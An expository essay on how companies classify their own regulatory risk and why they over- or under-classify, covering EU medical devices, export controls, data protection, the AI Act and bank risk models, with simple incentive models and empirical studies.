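# Over-classifying and under-classifying risk when companies assess themselves

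## What it means for a company to classify its own risk

Risk-based laws sort products, data uses or AI systems into classes and attach heavier duties to the higher ones. Under many of these laws, the company that will have to carry out the duties also decides which class its product belongs in. A company that picks too high a class pays for checks and paperwork the law does not require, while one that picks too low a class saves money by skipping required ones, at least until the error is discovered.

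A German dispute over a skin-check app shows how a product's risk class can determine whether it needs an outside check before sale. Patients photograph a patch of skin and fill in a medical history form, whose questions depend on the skin problem they pick from a list. A dermatologist reviews the material and sends back a diagnosis, sometimes with a prescription. EU law has four classes of medical device (I, IIa, IIb and III), and the maker had put its app in class I, the lowest. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) explains that a maker in class I can check its own product against the law, declare it compliant and sell it. In class IIa the app would have done the same things for patients, but the maker would have needed a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to examine devices before they go on sale. The firm says this compulsory outside check, called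 a third-party assessment, takes considerable money and time.

A competitor asked for a court order keeping the app off the market until it had a certificate for class IIa or higher. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the parties were Dermanostic and Onlinedoctor, which both sell health apps. The case depended on the meaning of "provide" in Rule 11 of the EU's device regulation, which puts software in class IIa or above if its purpose is to "provide information" for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and leaves other software in class I. On 10 January 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg found that the app did not belong in class IIa or above, but on 20 June 2024 the Higher Regional Court decided the opposite. It held that software can provide information without generating it, and that a form that steers the patient through the questions influences the diagnosis.

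The maker's original decision was a self-classification, meaning that the regulated party decides which risk class applies without prior approval by an authority. The correct class is the one that a competent authority or court would assign if it knew all the facts. Over-classification means choosing a higher class than the correct one, and under-classification means choosing a lower one. By the standard of the June judgment, the maker had under-classified its app. The law firm Gowling WLG lists unnecessary cost, slower innovation and perhaps a missed market as consequences of over-classification under the EU's AI Act, and fines, trouble with market access and a damaged reputation as consequences of under-classification.

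None of these terms implies a motive, so two adjectives specify it where it matters. Over-classification is defensive when a company chooses it to avoid sanctions or blame, and under-classification is strategic when a company chooses it to avoid the duties of the higher class. It is hard to say whether the Hamburg maker acted strategically, since a court shared its view of the app for five months.

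Classifying a risk is also a smaller task than managing it or reporting incidents, but it comes first and determines how much of either the law requires. The maker of the app manages the risk of a missed skin cancer when, for instance, it lets the dermatologist ask for a sharper photograph. It reports an incident when it informs the authority that a wrong diagnosis has harmed someone. Classification also comes first for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a commitment under which providers must divide four responsibilities among their staff: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A provider takes these on once its model counts as one with systemic risk, and it may organise them very well even if it has misjudged which of its models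 qualify. Some companies also accept the highest class and then neglect the work.

People outside the company may know about an incident, since it has a date and usually a victim, but a wrong risk classification can stay on file unnoticed for years if no one is harmed.

### Why legislators leave the choice to companies

One reason companies classify their own risk is that regulators would otherwise have too much to classify. Every item subject to US export controls needs a classification, which is either an entry on the Commerce Control List or the residual label EAR99. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, says that exporters of EAR99 items need no licence in most situations. If BIS had to approve every classification in advance, it would spend much of its time on goods it doesn't want to control. A data protection authority would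 have even more to review, because almost every business holds personal data.

Prior approval is also slow, and the office responsible for it may not be ready. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved them to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for the other. Its stated reasons include delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then produced one of the standards due. If the Act had required every provider to wait for an official ruling on its class, providers would have been waiting for authorities that member states were still setting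 up.

Companies also know their products better than officials do. According to the BIS guide for exporters, classifying an item requires a technical understanding of it and familiarity with a list of ten categories, each with five product groups. The engineers who designed the item already have that understanding, while an official has to ask them for it. The company has a further advantage under EU device law and for many AI systems, because the class depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the maker states for the product. The maker writes the instructions, sales material and technical documentation that an authority later uses to determine that purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) accordingly make the assessment the provider's responsibility, under the supervision of national authorities.

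But an authority that cannot classify a product without the company's help will also have trouble noticing that the company has classified it wrongly. An exporter in doubt can ask BIS for an official classification, and an AI provider can put questions to the Commission's service desk. However, the company has to ask, and a company that is content with a low class has little reason to.

### Four regimes and the developers' own thresholds

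Export controls, data protection, medical devices and the AI Act all rely on self-classification, but the consequences differ. In export control, the higher class consists of items on the control list, which may need a licence depending on where they are going and who will use them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, a company must judge whether a planned use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. If so, before it starts, it must write a data protection impact assessment that covers those risks and the measures against them.

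The AI Act lists uses that count as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of software that sorts job applicants' CVs. A provider whose system falls under a listed use may still conclude that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, that provider must document its reasoning before sale, register the system, and hand over the documentation if an authority asks. The 2026 amendment kept these duties and shortened the registration form. The classification rules for listed uses apply only from 2 December 2027, so there is no enforcement practice yet, and the AI Act's row in the table describes how the rules are meant to work.

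The last row concerns companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the most capable AI models. Their safety frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework or a law requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer tests its own model and decides whether it has reached a threshold. Developers wrote most of these rules for themselves, although the European Union's amending regulation confirms that only the Commission has the power to supervise general-purpose models in the EU.

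| Regime | Who classifies | What the higher class triggers | Who sees the decision | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | The exporter, or BIS if the exporter asks | A licence requirement for some destinations, users and uses | Customs, through export filings; BIS, if asked or if it investigates | BIS; another agency, if the item belongs under its rules |
| EU data protection | The company that decides why and how to use the data | A written impact assessment; consultation of the authority if high risk remains | Often nobody outside the company, unless the authority asks | The data protection authority; courts |
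| EU medical devices | The manufacturer | Third-party assessment by a notified body before sale | In most of class I, no outside assessor before sale; in higher classes, the notified body | Health authorities; courts, in Germany also at a competitor's request |
| EU AI Act, listed uses | The provider | Risk management, data governance, human oversight, documentation | Users of the EU database, in short form; authorities, in full on request | The national market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems; courts |
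| Developers' capability thresholds | The developer of the model | Stronger safeguards against misuse and theft | Readers of what the developer publishes; regulators where a law requires a report | No outside body under a purely voluntary framework; a regulator where a law gives it the power |

The checks in the last column mostly catch classes that are too low. The procedure on the European Commission's *Article 80* page begins when an authority has reason to think that a system is high-risk although its provider has declared that it is not. Article 80 has no counterpart for a provider that has taken on duties it does not owe. Competitors also have a reason to sue a rival that undercuts their prices by skipping the notified body, but not one that paid for an unnecessary certificate. Rulings therefore mostly concern classes that were too low, and nobody will ever correct the class of most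 over-classified products.

### When the correct class is unknown

The correct class is the one an authority or court would assign if it knew all the facts. A company often has to choose without a ruling to consult, and sometimes without all the facts.

In the Hamburg case, the facts were fairly clear, but the law was unsettled. The law firm CMS, in *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*, mentions that first-instance decisions had differed even before the appeal. A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny* sets out the objections to the final result. Critics argue that the patient provides the information and the app only forwards it. If forwarding were enough, any messaging program that carries a diagnosis would belong in class IIa. They add that the class should depend on the concrete risk, and that sending a photograph does not by itself make a wrong diagnosis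 more likely, particularly when the doctor can ask for another photograph. One could even argue that such an app is not a medical device. That makes three defensible answers for one product, and other courts may still disagree with Hamburg.

Suppose a rival with a near-identical app had obtained a class IIa certificate from a notified body in 2023. In February 2024, with only the first judgment to go by, the rival would have seemed to have wasted its money. By July it would have seemed prudent, though neither its app nor its reasons had changed.

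Official guidance reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. The AI Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The Commission released a draft for consultation in May, noting that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even a direct answer from a regulator may leave questions open. BIS rules forbid an exporter that receives an official classification to cite it as evidence that the government has found the item to be subject to BIS regulations. The item might fall under another agency's jurisdiction.

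With capability thresholds, the facts are in doubt. A model that fails a dangerous task in the developer's tests may succeed later with better tools or instructions, so even an honest developer may not know whether the model crosses the threshold. If the threshold exists only in the developer's own framework, no authority will rule on it either, and judging whether the classification is correct means imagining what a well-informed regulator would have decided.

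For these reasons, the class a company chooses doesn't prove that it was being cautious or evasive. A company may put its product in the high-risk class because it fears a fine, because it misread the rule, or because the product belongs there. The AI Act treats the error and the motive separately. Under Article 80, if an authority overturns a provider's classification, the provider must bring the system into compliance and faces a fine if it doesn't do so in time. A provider that misclassified "in order to circumvent" the requirements faces a fine for the misclassification itself. To impose that second fine, the authority has to establish the provider's intent, which requires evidence beyond the class the provider chose.

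## What makes over-classification or under-classification pay

A company that classifies its own product often has to guess what an authority or court would decide. Suppose it assigns probability q to the higher class being correct. Choosing that class has a tier cost C, which covers compliance, delay and lost sales. It may also bring benefits B, such as a better reputation with customers. The legal scholar Krawiec describes another benefit: in many fields, US law reduces or removes the liability of organisations that can show "effective" internal compliance structures, although there is little evidence that such structures prevent misconduct.

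The lower class costs nothing at first. If it is wrong, an authority discovers the error with probability d, and discovery costs the company F, which includes the fine and any sales it loses if it has to withdraw the product. The expected sanction for a wrongly low class is therefore dF. But the company isn't certain that the low class is wrong, so it multiplies dF by q. The higher class is the cheaper choice when q × dF is greater than C − B, or

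q > (C − B) / (dF).

The fraction on the right is the classification cut-off, which is how probable the higher class must seem before the company chooses it. A company with a cut-off of 0.1 chooses the higher class on a slight suspicion that it is correct. If the cut-off is above 1, the company stays in the lower class even when it is certain the higher one is correct. The formula contains no penalty for choosing too high a class because the authorities mostly check for classes that are too low.

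Society has a different sum to do. Let H be the harm that a truly high-risk product would cause in the lower class, and r the share of that harm that the higher class would prevent. Society gains from the higher class when q × rH is greater than C, or

q > C / (rH).

Now suppose that the higher class brings the company no benefits (B = 0) and costs it exactly what it costs society. The company's cut-off is then C/(dF) and society's is C/(rH), so which is lower depends only on the expected sanction, dF, and the harm that the higher class would prevent, rH. If dF is larger, the company's cut-off is too low and it over-classifies more often than society would like. If dF is smaller, the cut-off is too high and the company under-classifies. Expensive duties don't explain under-classification in this simple case, because a higher C also makes the higher class less worthwhile for society.

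### A worked example

Two of the figures in this example are real. The tier cost C is €400,000, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives as the upper estimate for making an AI system comply with the EU's AI Act. The cost of discovery F is €15 million, the Act's fixed ceiling on fines for most breaches of a provider's duties. The rest is invented: the higher class brings no benefits, it prevents €1 million of harm (rH) if the product belongs there, and the chance of discovery is 10%, 5% or 1%.

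| Chance of discovery (d) | Expected sanction (dF) | Company's cut-off | Society's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €1,500,000 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 5% | €750,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 1% | €150,000 | 2.67 (never chooses the higher class) | 0.40 |

If ten products each have a 30% chance of belonging in the higher class and d = 10%, the company puts all ten there. That costs €4 million and prevents about €3 million of harm, because only about three of the ten belong there. If each product's chance is 50% and d = 5%, the company leaves all ten in the lower class. It saves €4 million, but the higher class would have prevented about €5 million of harm.

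But some over-classification is worthwhile. If the company had put those last ten products in the higher class, about five would have been over-classified, and society would still have had a net gain of €1 million. Over-classification is wasteful only when it results from a cut-off lower than society's.

The €400,000 is on the high side. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), it is probably the sum of two numbers from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had helped to write. These are €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 to maintain it for a year. Such a system is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products, and a company that already has one doesn't pay to set it up again. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), European Commission staff say that most companies making AI systems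 already have one. A lower tier cost reduces both cut-offs in the same proportion. With CEPS's lowest estimate for setting up the system, €193,000, society's cut-off falls to 0.19, but a company with a 1% chance of discovery still never chooses the higher class. The €15 million is the maximum fine, and an authority might impose much less.

### Sales lost to rivals

C cancels only if the company and society face the same cost, and they often don't. While a company waits for a certificate, some of its customers may buy from a rival. If the rival's product is just as good, the profit moves from one company to another and society loses nothing. This lost profit, L, raises the company's cut-off to (C + L)/(dF), where C is now only the part of the tier cost that society also bears. Society's cut-off doesn't change.

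In the example with d = 10%, the company was too cautious. If it also expects to lose €200,000 of profit to rivals, its cut-off rises to 0.40, the same as society's. If it expects to lose more than that, it under-classifies, even though the expected sanction is larger than the harm at stake.

Competition can also leave every company worse off. Suppose two rivals each have a product with q = 0.45, and whichever chooses the lower class alone takes €300,000 of profit from the other. If both choose the higher class, each pays €400,000. If both choose the lower class, each expects to pay €675,000 in sanctions. Both would be better off if they both chose the higher class, but neither will choose it. If its rival is in the higher class, a company can reduce its expected cost to €375,000 by moving down and taking the €300,000. If its rival is in the lower class, moving up would cost it €700,000,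 compared with an expected €675,000 for staying. Each company therefore has good reason to want a court to settle the matter for everyone, or to sue its rival, as one of the two telemedicine companies did in Hamburg.

The effect reverses if a higher class attracts customers. A certificate that wins €300,000 of profit from rivals benefits the company but not society, and the company may over-classify to get it.

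### Why a company may prefer not to test

A company can often find out more about the correct class by testing its product. This example uses the earlier case where the chance of discovery is 1%, with q equal to 0.2 and a test that is free and always right. If the company doesn't test, it stays in the lower class and expects to pay 0.2 × €150,000, or €30,000.

If the company does test, a positive result, meaning that the higher class is correct, creates a document. An authority that finds it can prove that the company knew, and employees who have read it may talk. Suppose the document raises the expected sanction from €150,000 to €500,000. That is more than the tier cost of €400,000, so the company accepts the higher class. A positive result has a 20% chance, so the expected cost of testing is €80,000. The expected cost of not testing is 20% of €150,000, or €30,000, so the company is €50,000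 better off if it doesn't test.

A negative result doesn't make up for this, because the company was going to choose the lower class anyway. But the test is valuable to society. Without it, the product stays in the lower class and the expected preventable harm is €200,000. Testing reduces society's expected cost to the same €80,000 that the company pays.

Testing never hurts the company if sanctions do not depend on what it knew. If a test showed that its product was high-risk, the expected sanction would still be €150,000, so the company would stay in the lower class. Overall, its expected cost would still be €30,000. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the company wants to test. Testing reduces its expected cost from €300,000 in sanctions to €80,000, because it then accepts the higher class only if the product belongs there. Punishing companies more for what they knew discourages testing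 only where the expected sanction for an ignorant company with a high-risk product is below the tier cost.

Economists have found similar effects in models of product safety. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good news and withhold bad news, and customers can't tell whether a silent company is hiding bad news or never investigated. If disclosure is mandatory, companies can't hide bad news, so information is worth less to them and they collect less of it. Information still has some value because good news increases sales, but a self-classifying company that would have chosen the lower class anyway doesn't get even that benefit. Polinsky and Shavell also find that the disclosure rule makes no difference under strict liability,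 where a company pays for any harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers then always receive compensation, so they have no reason to care about the risk.

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) adds a regulator who can investigate a product only after it reaches the market. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown and fines companies for products whose harm is known, a company has no reason to investigate. It does have a reason if the regulator can ban a product without proof of harm and the fine for a known harm is moderate, because evidence may then prevent a ban. In a contest where the winner takes the whole market, each company investigates less than a monopolist would, because the effort takes resources away from winning. Together, the companies may still investigate more than a monopolist would, particularly when luck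 plays a large part in who wins.

Lee finds in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* that a seller who is liable even for unforeseeable harm has conflicting incentives about secret testing. It may test too much, so that it can drop or fix a harmful product before the public notices, or too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result.

The same concern appears in writing about AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger unless the law requires documentation and someone outside the company examines it. *Expert Survey* (2025) notes that developers can have an incentive to understate what a model can do to meet regulatory standards. It's difficult to measure how often this happens, because a test that a company decided not to run leaves no result.

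### When the legal line is uncertain

A company can also change its product to move it further from the higher class. The maker of the Hamburg skin app, for example, might have replaced its guided questionnaire with an empty text box, which would have been less useful to patients but also less likely to count as influencing a diagnosis. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) ask how far a company will keep from a legal line when it doesn't know exactly where a court will draw it. They followed it with a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

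In the 1985 model, a company chooses a level of risk x. More risk means more profit for the company and more harm h(x) to other people. If a court decides that x was above the legal limit, which it does with probability p(x), the company pays for all the harm. Let x* be the level that is best for society. At x*, two incentives pull the company in opposite directions:

- The company may escape liability, in which case it doesn't pay for the extra harm. This encourages it to take more risk, with a strength of [1 − p(x*)] × h′(x*), where h′ is how fast harm rises with risk.
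- If the company takes a little less risk, it is less likely to be liable at all. This encourages caution, with a strength of p′(x*) × h(x*), where p′ is how fast the chance of liability rises with risk.

A company is too cautious if its incentive to reduce its chance of liability is stronger than its hope of escaping liability, and not cautious enough if the hope is stronger.

Drivers who don't know the speed limit face a similar choice. Suppose 50 km/h is the best speed for everyone and the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 48 and 52. A driver at 50 has a 50% chance of breaking it, and each km/h less reduces that chance by 25 percentage points. Slowing to 48 removes the risk and adds almost no time to the trip, so the driver goes slightly slower than the best speed. Now suppose the limit could be anywhere between 10 and 90. A driver at 50 still has a 50% chance of breaking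 it, but each km/h less reduces that chance by only 1.25 points. Slowing down hardly helps, so the driver may as well speed up and hope the limit is high. Moderate uncertainty therefore tends to make people too cautious, while great uncertainty can make them not cautious enough.

The result also depends on what a liable company has to pay. Calfee and Craswell compare full damages with a rule under which the company pays only for the harm beyond what the legal limit would have allowed. Under that rule, a company just over the limit pays almost nothing, so it gains little by staying well within the limit and never takes too much care. The result is similar in the classification model. If a company that is caught pays for the whole harm H, its expected sanction is dH, and it is too cautious whenever d is greater than r. If it pays only for the harm that the higher class would have prevented,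 its expected sanction is d × rH. Unless discovery is certain, this is less than rH and the company under-classifies.

An old remedy for weak detection is to divide the penalty by the chance of punishment. In the worked example, a fine of rH/d would give the company the same cut-off as society. That fine would be €10 million at a 10% chance of discovery, €20 million at 5% and €100 million at 1%. Calfee and Craswell confirm that this works when there are only two options, such as two risk classes. When the company can also choose how far to stay from the line, the same multiplier can make it too cautious, and under full damages the right multiplier is sometimes below one.

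Their analysis is theoretical, and they admit that very little is known about how changing a standard's wording affects the spread of court decisions. It's therefore hard to predict whether a particular rule is vague enough to make companies careless. Companies seem to dislike vagueness, though. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised corporations lobby for clearer standards and will accept less favourable rules to get them.

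### How high fines produce useless reports

Banks that report suspicious transactions face nearly the same decision as companies that classify products. A bank judges how likely a transfer is to be money laundering and decides whether to report it. Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that US authorities fine banks for failing to report transactions that turn out to be money laundering, but not for reporting innocent ones.

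His model gives the same cut-off as the one for risk classes. The bank reports a transaction when the probability of money laundering exceeds the cost of a report divided by the expected sanction for missing a case. Reports are cheap because each takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours, according to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US agency that collects them. In an invented example, if a report costs $150 and the expected sanction for a missed case is $150,000, the cut-off is one in 1,000. The bank will then report a transfer that it thinks has a one in 500 chance of being criminal.

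In Takáts's model, the government can see that a bank filed a report but not how suspicious the bank found the transfer. If the fine is too low, the bank doesn't bother to monitor its customers. With a moderate fine, it monitors them and reports only the suspicious transfers, so investigators know where to look. If the fine is very high, the bank reports everything, and investigators learn as little as if it had reported nothing. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because it also pays for the monitoring and the paperwork.

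Takáts concludes that fines should go down when money laundering becomes more harmful. The government then investigates more, which already increases the chance that it will catch a bank's omission, so a lower fine keeps the bank's expected sanction the same. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, and warns that technology that makes reporting cheaper will make excessive reporting worse. The same reasoning applies to risk classes where the higher class requires only some paperwork. If companies put almost everything in that class, an authority can no longer use it to decide which products to examine.

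His evidence comes from the United States between the mid-1990s and 2004. Fines and restitution payments rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell, although estimates of the amount of money laundered hardly changed. In 2005 FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks file reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

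These figures fit the theory but don't prove it. The series are short, and prosecutions began to fall before the Patriot Act of 2001, which Takáts sees as a major cause of higher fines. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities. FinCEN's complaint is better evidence of the motive because it describes banks that report to protect themselves.

Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, report that in most countries banks and others feared sanctions for not reporting, so they filed more reports, and the quality fell. This didn't happen in the Netherlands, so a duty to report suspicions doesn't have to lead to large numbers of useless reports. Meinzer (2025), in *Know your red flags*, describes a sharp increase in reports after record fines on large financial institutions, which left investigators with a growing number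 to work through.

### Do companies really calculate like this?

Probably few companies calculate a cut-off from q, d and F. The model can still apply if they become more cautious when sanctions rise and less cautious when caution loses them more business. The increase in bank reports is evidence for the effect of sanctions. As evidence for the effect of lost business, Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2022) find in *Dirty Money* that banks under more pressure to make profits adopt laxer reporting policies, which attract criminal customers. They also find more reports in counties where banks face more competition, and attribute this to the extra suspicious activity that lax banks attract. This makes Takáts's evidence harder to interpret, because a rise in the number of reports may mean that banks have become more cautious or that they have more crime to report.

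According to Yew and colleagues, Chrysler designed a small vehicle for 2001 to count as a light truck, which had to meet less demanding environmental requirements than a passenger car. The vehicle met the definition, so this wasn't misclassification, but it suggests that a company may consider the cost of meeting a class's requirements as early as the design stage.

Companies can depart from the model. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a mathematical study of how to design rules that keep non-compliant providers out of the market, assumes that providers maximise their expected gains. It acknowledges that real ones may be averse to risk, limited in their reasoning or able to coordinate with one another. Calfee and Craswell show that aversion to risk makes a company more cautious under full damages, because it will pay extra to avoid a large loss. A small company may be less cautious.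 If it has only €2 million, a €15 million fine can't take more than that, and at a 10% chance of discovery its expected sanction is at most €200,000. With a tier cost of €400,000, the fine alone would not make it choose the higher class.

The chance of discovery is the number companies are least likely to know. They may think discovery is likely if they have just read about a rival's fine, or assume it won't happen if they have never heard of an inspection. Their cut-offs depend on these impressions, so one well-publicised case could change a whole industry's behaviour even if the real chance of discovery stays the same.

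The person who chooses the class may also have different interests from the company. A compliance officer who picks too low a class may lose their job if an authority finds out, while someone else's budget covers the cost of an unnecessarily high class. A product manager who has promised a launch date may favor the lower class for the same product.

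## How strategic misclassification is told apart from honest error

A company that gains from classifying its risk too low may still have done so by mistake, and from outside the mistake looks the same as deliberate misclassification. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is an example. It covers automated tools that help select people for jobs or promotions. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which administers the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers may not use such a tool without a bias audit and notices to the people it screens. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices.

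The 373 employers without a published audit may not have broken the law. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides conclusions based on other factors. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets this test, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls their discretion "unfettered". Some of the 373 may not use such software at all.

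Suppose one of them does rank applicants with software and has decided that the law doesn't apply. There are at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happened at the employer | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A busy manager misread the rule | Companies err in both directions, and no more often when they gain from it |
| A consistent lean caused by unclear rules | The manager read "most important factor" the way most people do, but a court would not | People with nothing at stake make the same mistake, and stop when the rule becomes clearer |
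| Lawful redesign | The employer told recruiters to give the interview more weight than the software's score | An inspector finds that the practice really changed and the lower class is correct |
| Knowing misclassification | The score decides who gets an interview, and the employer knows it | The company's records, prices or dealings with others contradict the risk it declared |

Lawful redesign isn't misclassification, though it also leaves no audit to find. Giving up the tool leaves none either, and some employers responded this way, judging by the title of Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

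The employers had a motive to stay silent, but that is not evidence that any particular employer acted on it. The city can fine them $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, so at a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine for a first violation is $50. Consumer Reports says that publishing a bad audit may be riskier than publishing none.

A company can misclassify a risk strategically without knowing that the classification is wrong. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the higher class is correct and chooses the lower one to save money, it is taking a gamble rather than lying. Errors that become more common as the gain from them grows are evidence of strategy. To show that the company knew its classification was wrong, an investigator also needs evidence of what it believed.

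Random errors can be more common in one direction than the other. Suppose 90 of 100 products belong in the lower risk class and the other 10 in the higher, and companies misjudge one product in ten in each class. They will over-classify nine products and under-classify one, even though no company favors either class. Researchers therefore have to compare the error rates within each class, not just the number of errors in each direction.

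### When several companies judge the same item

Much of the best evidence comes from banks. Under Basel II, a set of international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks may use their own models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default within a year. The higher the estimate, the more capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank needs. A bank therefore gains from understating risk, just as a company gains from choosing too low a class. This isn't pure self-classification, because supervisors approve the models in advance, and the bank states a number instead of choosing a class.

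Several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the same borrower's chance of default. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared the estimates of nine large US banks. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently higher or lower than the rest. For the others, the differences look more like random error than a habit of understating risk. Banks can also disagree for good reasons. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, consider incentives, different credit models and private information about the borrower as sources of disagreement.

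Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found that individual banks consistently estimated risk higher or lower than their peers. They compared fifteen banks' estimates from 2010 to 2013 with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter. Random errors should roughly cancel out over hundreds of loans, but one bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. Three banks tended to estimate below the median, and most of the others tended to estimate above it.

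The low estimates tended to come from banks that were short of capital. If a bank's capital was one percentage point lower relative to its risk-weighted assets, its default estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, when the median estimate was 0.7%. The same bank also tended to give lower estimates when its capital was lower. The pattern was stronger for borrowers that weren't publicly traded, where outsiders have less information with which to challenge an estimate. A bank that sincerely worries less about risk might also give low estimates, but a fixed attitude to risk doesn't easily explain either of these last two findings.

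Plosser and Santos measure how far a bank's estimates tend to fall above or below the median of its peers. This does not show how well the estimates predict defaults, because the median itself can be wrong. If all fifteen banks had halved their estimates, they would still have agreed with one another just as well.

Similar comparisons are possible for chemicals in the European Union. Companies that make or import a hazardous substance classify its hazards themselves and notify the European Chemicals Agency, which publishes the classifications in an inventory. Several companies may list the same substance under different hazard classes. The law requires them to make every effort to agree, but it allows some differences, because one company's product may contain an impurity that another's does not. A researcher who finds a disagreement therefore has to check first whether the companies' products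 have the same composition.

For some substances, the EU later sets a binding classification for particular hazards. Researchers can treat this classification as close to correct and compare the companies' earlier choices with it. But authorities tend to start with substances they already suspect of being dangerous, so the comparison is more likely to find classes that were too low than too high.

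### When the outcome is known later

Another approach is to compare risk estimates with what later happened. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares German banks' estimates with later defaults. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 used their own models. Supervisors approved these models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital requirement for some loans but not for others. The bank had to produce estimates for both groups because it needed them to get the remaining models approved.

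| German loans, 2008–2012 | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks' risk estimates were too low in every year for loans where the estimates affected capital, but about right or slightly too pessimistic for other loans. The recession can't explain this difference, because it affected both groups of loans. Differences between borrowers can't fully explain it either. When two banks lent to the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29% lower if it determined capital.

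The understatement was also largest where it saved the most capital. The capital requirement rises steeply at low default probabilities and more slowly at higher ones, so a bank saves most by making an already safe loan look a little safer. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. Honest banks would show some of this gap too, because any group of unusually low estimates includes some that are low by accident. But accidental errors should also make the highest estimates too high, and in the quarter of loans with the highest estimates, 1.2 times as many borrowers defaulted as the banks had predicted. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

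The interest rates suggest that the banks knew they were understating risk, since they charged more for the loans they reported as safer. The higher rates also count against a more innocent explanation, that the most optimistic bank tends to win a borrower's business and so ends up with the loans it has honestly misjudged. An optimistic bank would be expected to charge less. Behn and colleagues accept that such unconscious effects may have played some part, and say that their paper is not about outright fraud. The loan officers who set the rates may also have known things that never reached the people running the models.

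If banks were understating risk on purpose, they did it discreetly. Their estimates were too low mostly for new loans. By 2009, the shortfall was 0.8 percentage points larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Banks didn't cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules, which supervisors would probably have noticed. Supervisors also examined the models one at a time and couldn't see the interest rates, so they had less evidence than the researchers did.

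Banks also state how much they could lose in a day of trading. In the usual version, losses should exceed the stated amount on one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter. This rate should be the same however risky the trading is, because a bank that takes larger risks should state a larger amount. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches at 16 large banks from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 a quarter, close to what accurate reporting would produce, but it combines 0.09 a quarter before 2007 with 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

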